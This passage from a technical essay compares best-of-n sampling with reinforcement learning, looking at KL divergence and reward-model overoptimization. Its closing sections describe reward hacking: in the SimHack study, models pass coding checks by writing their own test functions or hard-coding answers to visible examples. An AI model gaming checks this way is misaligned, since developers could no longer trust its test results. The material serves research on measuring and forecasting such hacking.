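Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point. The penalty therefore did not let training reach a given gold reward with less KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so it affected gold reward much as stopping training early would.

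The penalty raised the proxy reward for a given KL, as the theory of exponential tilting predicts. But it did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was apparently error. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments because it only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

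Later results differ from task to task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model under six penalty strengths and compared the results with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On one task, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 82.5% of problems under the strongest penalty, compared with 79.7% for rehearsal. On another task, the figures were 20.7% for the same penalty and 81.6% for rehearsal. Staying close to the reference policy can prevent learning if that policy is not already good at the task, but does little harm if it is.

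### Where the extra nats go

Suppose we sort the reference policy's responses to a prompt into 100 bands by proxy reward. By the chain rule, the KL of any new policy splits into two parts:

KL = (KL between the two distributions over bands) + (average KL within the bands)

The KL between bands comes from moving probability from one reward level to another, while the KL within bands comes from moving it among responses that score about the same, which changes the proxy reward very little. For best-of-n, nearly all of the KL is between bands, because the density ratio depends only on rank and hardly varies inside a narrow band. In reinforcement learning, the density ratio can also vary among responses with similar scores, so more of the KL can be within bands.

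Suppose training changes ten independent habits of style, such as opening with a greeting or ending with a question, that have no effect on the reward. Moving each habit from 50% to 90% of responses adds 0.37 nats of KL, or 3.7 nats for all ten, which is more than the KL of best-of-64.

The reinforcement learning objective does not favor spending KL to change the relative odds of equally good responses. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum is exponential tilting, which preserves the base policy apart from the tilt, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) notes. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds. Without a penalty, the objective does not depend on how the policy distributes probability among equally good responses. The wasted KL must therefore come from the training process, and current practice often leaves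 it unpenalized. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance with no KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning probably spends more KL partly because each update makes a whole high-scoring response more probable, including the parts that had nothing to do with its score. If a high-scoring response happened to open with "Certainly", the update favours that opening too. Over many batches these accidental changes should partly cancel, but an objective without a KL penalty does nothing to reverse the ones that remain. Shared parameters probably contribute too, because an update that helps on one prompt changes behaviour on others. These side effects can be systematic, which would fit the growth of KL with the square of the number of steps better than random changes do. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how much each effect adds. They explain the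 difference only by saying that best-of-n searches very locally around the initial policy, while reinforcement learning keeps modifying the latest one.

Some of the extra KL may also be useful. Best-of-n uses the reward model when it answers, so it can discard bad attempts. A trained model gets one attempt without any scoring, so it may have to write differently from the first token to reach the same quality. The extra KL is all waste only if a network could learn to reproduce the winners of best-of-n without changing anything else.

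### Ten nats of training and 60,000 samples

OpenAI reported in 2022 that in settings such as summarization, it could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Reaching the same KL with best-of-n takes n ≈ 60,000. However, the two methods can put different amounts of pressure on the reward model at the same KL. In the illustrative table, reinforcement learning has a gold reward of 0.70 at 10 nats. Best-of-n reaches that reward at 3.4 nats, with about 84 samples, while its gold reward is still rising. A reward model that withstands 10 nats of reinforcement learning could therefore fail under best-of-60,000.

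In WebGPT, best-of-64 beat the trained model with at most 3.2 nats of KL, which may reflect the same efficiency, although the extra browsing complicates the comparison. OpenAI concluded that, in general, best-of-n gains more per nat at small KLs and reinforcement learning needs less computation at large ones.

Coste and colleagues ran both PPO and best-of-n on open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. PPO ran for 3,000 steps, and best-of-n sampling took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. They found overoptimization hard to observe with best-of-n, and flipped training labels partly to make it visible.

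Their ensembles are the clearest example of how best-of-n can mislead as a test. Conservative scoring prevented any decline under best-of-n, but it only reduced overoptimization under PPO without a KL penalty. A developer who had seen only the best-of-n curves would have judged these ensembles safe.

With ensembles, adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance, and training with noisy labels stayed stable even when Coste and colleagues extended it to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, since a large penalty can also stop training well before the peak.

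The two methods also failed differently when asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The best-of-n policy with a single reward model gave a short answer that named the right airport but mentioned an irrelevant direct flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the reference policy, which presumably rarely writes answers like PPO's.

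### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Direct methods* train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which runs the tilting formula backwards. If the ideal policy is the reference policy tilted by the reward, then

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + constant

so the policy's own log density ratio can serve as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the comparisons. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same quantity with a squared loss and a hinge loss.

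*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested all three methods on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a loose KL constraint, the best result often came after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

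They also fitted the reinforcement learning law to these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore do not show which of the two laws has the right shape. With 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to three percentage points, which would make it hard to distinguish two similar curves.

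Direct methods never query a reward model on new responses, so the usual account of overoptimization does not apply directly. Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization in these methods to the data, which cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and leave the policy's behaviour on the rest almost unconstrained. In their example there are three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other preferring 2 to 1. DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that gives responses 1 and 2 equally often, including one that gives each half the time and one that almost always gives response 3, which is in neither comparison. These two policies have the same loss, although their KLs from the reference policy can be very different.

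Response length accounted for some of the policy's movement away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log density ratio of each response on its length, and the fit was much closer for the smallest model than for larger ones. Controlling for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL but did not remove the overoptimization.

### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

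Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The KL is especially easy to calculate when the reward is pass-or-fail. If a policy always solves a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, its KL from the reference on that problem is only 6.9 nats, provided the relative probabilities of the correct responses stay the same.

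Actual training appears to use far more KL than best-of-n. Chen and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model intensively on a fixed batch of 1,000 mathematics prompts with 16 responses each. They then used this model as a teacher and trained a fresh copy of the original to follow its token preferences while staying close to the original. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems.

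| Model | Average score | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.9 | 0 |
| Teacher | 73.8 | 0.041 |
| Earlier checkpoint of the teacher | 70.6 | 0.022 |
| Student | 71.1 | 0.010 |

The student kept 54% of the teacher's gain with a quarter of its KL. This alone is weak evidence of waste, because a quarter of the KL should give half the gain if gains grow with the square root of KL. The earlier checkpoint is better evidence, since it scored slightly lower than the student with more than twice the KL. After three rounds with fresh data, the student reached a score of 76.4 at a KL of 0.037, while continuing to train the teacher directly gave 74.0 at 0.054. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the teacher's divergence was unnecessary drift.

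The student also drifts far. At 0.010 nats per token, a 10,000-token response adds up to 100 nats, while an ideal reweighting would need only a few. That reweighting is a demanding standard, though, because the model has to find the answers without the checking program. The paper does not compare either model with best-of-n.

I found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that runs reinforcement learning and best-of-n against the same reward on a current reasoning model and measures KL in the same way, so it is unclear whether the gap that Gao and colleagues found has widened or narrowed since 2022.

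### Choosing a common axis

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. KL gives clean trends within one method, but the same KL can mean mild optimization in one method and severe optimization in another.

Proxy reward is a better measure than KL for comparing the two methods. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. Early in training, though, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer who used a best-of-n curve to predict gold reward from proxy reward during training would therefore overestimate it at first and underestimate its peak. Proxy reward also has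 no natural unit, so scores can be compared only within one reward model or after rescaling to a common standard.

Win rate under the proxy avoids the question of units. Best-of-n without ties wins with probability n/(n+1), so a trained policy with win rate w matches best-of-n with

n = w / (1 − w)

Suppose a trained policy beats the reference policy 98.5% of the time by proxy score and has a measured KL of 25 nats. Best-of-64 gets the same win rate with 3.2 nats, so about 22 of the trained policy's nats weren't needed for that win rate. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites work from 2023 in which best-of-n gave consistently good win rates for its KL and often beat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

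Win rate stops being informative once it is close to 100%. Best-of-1,000 loses one comparison in 1,001 and best-of-10,000 loses one in 10,001, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. If a trained policy outscores every reference sample, no practical n matches it, but the result still shows that training has gone beyond anything a best-of-n test could have covered.

Each axis leaves something out, so it is most sensible to report two. Proxy win rate or proxy reward measures how much training has optimized against the reward model, and KL measures how far the policy has moved for any reason. Subtracting the KL of best-of-n at the same win rate from the measured KL then gives a rough estimate of the drift.

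### What a best-of-n test predicts about a training run

Best-of-n is a reasonable way to rank reward models before training. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold reward under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped under both. Held-out loss is a poorer guide. Of the five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on the same data, best-of-n did not overoptimize the one with the highest loss but did overoptimize others with lower losses.

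If gold reward falls at a small n, the reward model overrates responses that the reference policy gives fairly often, and training is likely to reinforce them too. Training may still reinforce overrated responses when gold reward keeps rising with n, because a rising curve rules out common errors at the strengths tested but gives little evidence about rare ones. The number of nats at which gold reward peaks under best-of-n also does not predict where it will peak in training.

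The two methods differ most on rare behaviour. Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely, and it starts afresh on each prompt. Training carries what it learns from one prompt to the next, so it can reach a rare behaviour in stages. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. Best-of-1,000 returns the exploit on at most 0.1% of prompts. But if the first step alone raises the score, training makes that step common, and the complete exploit then appears in about one in a thousand responses.

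In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how exploits spread in 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each of the two environments had a deliberate loophole. A model could pass one by writing its own test function and the other by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

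The initial policy's hacking rate did not determine the onset. A policy that hacked more at the start could take substantially longer to reach it, and one that hardly hacked at all could discover the exploit and amplify it rapidly. Results from the same initial policy also varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt. In the hard-coding environment, sloppy solutions that passed only the visible examples were fairly common at the start and outright hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

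Best-of-n would miss this even with an unlimited number of samples. A hack and a correct solution earn the same reward in these environments, so best-of-n picks between them in the same ratio as the reference policy produces them. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, best-of-n returns a hack about 0.5% of the time, however large n is. On a problem that the policy never solves, the hack is the only response that passes, and best-of-64 returns it 6% of the time. During training, the model can learn the hack on such problems and then apply it to those it could have solved. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems. That order leaves the difficult problems to the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with the hacks.

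The researchers' own forecasting method, a simulator, uses samples from the initial policy but also needs records of actual training. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups not included in the fitting data. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator covers only kinds of hacking that the researchers can already detect, and it assigns a small assumed probability to any that did not appear in the initial samples.
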